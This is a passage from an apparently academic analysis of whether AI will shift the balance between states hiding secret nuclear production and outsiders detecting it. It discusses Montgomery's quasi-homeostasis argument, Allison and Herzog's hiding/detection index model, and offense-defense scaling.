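Montgomery expects little net change, and his argument does not require detectors to win the race. He borrows the term "quasi-homeostasis" from the political scientist Robert Jervis for a system in which each side's response to the other reduces the total change. AI might help a state develop centrifuge parts quickly, but it might also help outsiders locate the centrifuges. Better satellites expose more sites, but governments also learn which kinds of site are easy to find. Montgomery made an earlier version of this argument in *Double or Nothing?*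 (2020), which is about the effects of dual-use technologies on strategic stability.

His historical evidence is that earlier waves of technology led neither to runaway proliferation nor to general disarmament. The number of states able to build a bomb has grown much faster than the number that have one. This is good evidence about how many states acquire nuclear weapons, but weaker evidence about how easily secret production is detected. If few governments want the weapons, the balance between hiding and finding could shift a long way before the number of nuclear-armed states visibly changed.

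Trinkunas and Lin (2026) make a similar point about nuclear stability, where new technologies may undermine the balance between rivals. They think adversaries may be able to use the same technologies to restore it, but say it is not yet clear how. The mechanism is clearer for secret production, since trade analysts and a weapons programme's planners could both use the same language model, though they would not necessarily benefit equally.

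Allison and Herzog's model cannot directly represent AI helping one side more than the other, because a point on either index always changes the detection probability by the same amount. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a model of AI in cybersecurity, measures this difference by dividing the harm from one more unit of attacking AI by the protection from one more unit of defensive AI. Equal additions to both sides help the defender when this ratio is below 1 and the attacker when it is above 1. The ratio can rise as the defender invests more, so a defender's early advantage may not last.

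Equal growth on both sides can still favour one of them. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, rising investment by the two sides favoured the attacker when investment was low and the defender when it was high. The search for secret plants might follow the same pattern if the first few sensors leave large gaps that later ones close, but nobody has tested this.

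What counts as equal improvement for hiders and detectors depends on whether the model compares their indices by difference or by ratio. Allison and Herzog use the difference. If both indices doubled, from 20 to 40 for hiders and from 50 to 100 for detectors, the detectors' lead would grow from 30 points to 60, and detection would become more certain. If the outcome depended on the ratio, doubling both would change nothing. Since neither index has a unit, no measurement can show which rule is right.

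Work on detection may also help with hiding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developing AI for defence can speed up offensive capabilities and shift the balance in ways that are hard to predict. A program that recognises hidden plants could let a government check whether its own plant is recognisable before anyone else looks. If every 10 points of progress in detection also added 4 points to hiding, the model's 32-point investment would be worth only about 19 points.

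In Allison and Herzog's framework, there could be little net change in two ways. Detection could improve as fast as general-purpose AI, with a ceiling at least as high as hiding's and a delay shorter than detection's head start. Or hiding could improve much less than AI itself does. If physical limits and poor organisation kept the hiding index below 45, outsiders would still catch at least 89 per cent of attempts even if detection did not improve. Such limited improvement in hiding is more plausible for plutonium than for centrifuge plants, because AI could do more to reduce the traces that centrifuge plants leave.

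Montgomery also relies partly on governments strengthening controls after a failure, as they did after discovering Iraq's programme and Khan's network. He expects them to do so again if a new technology makes proliferation much easier. But on the shared curve, another six-year delay, like the one between the discoveries in Iraq and the model Additional Protocol, would use up the detectors' whole head start even if AI grows slowly.
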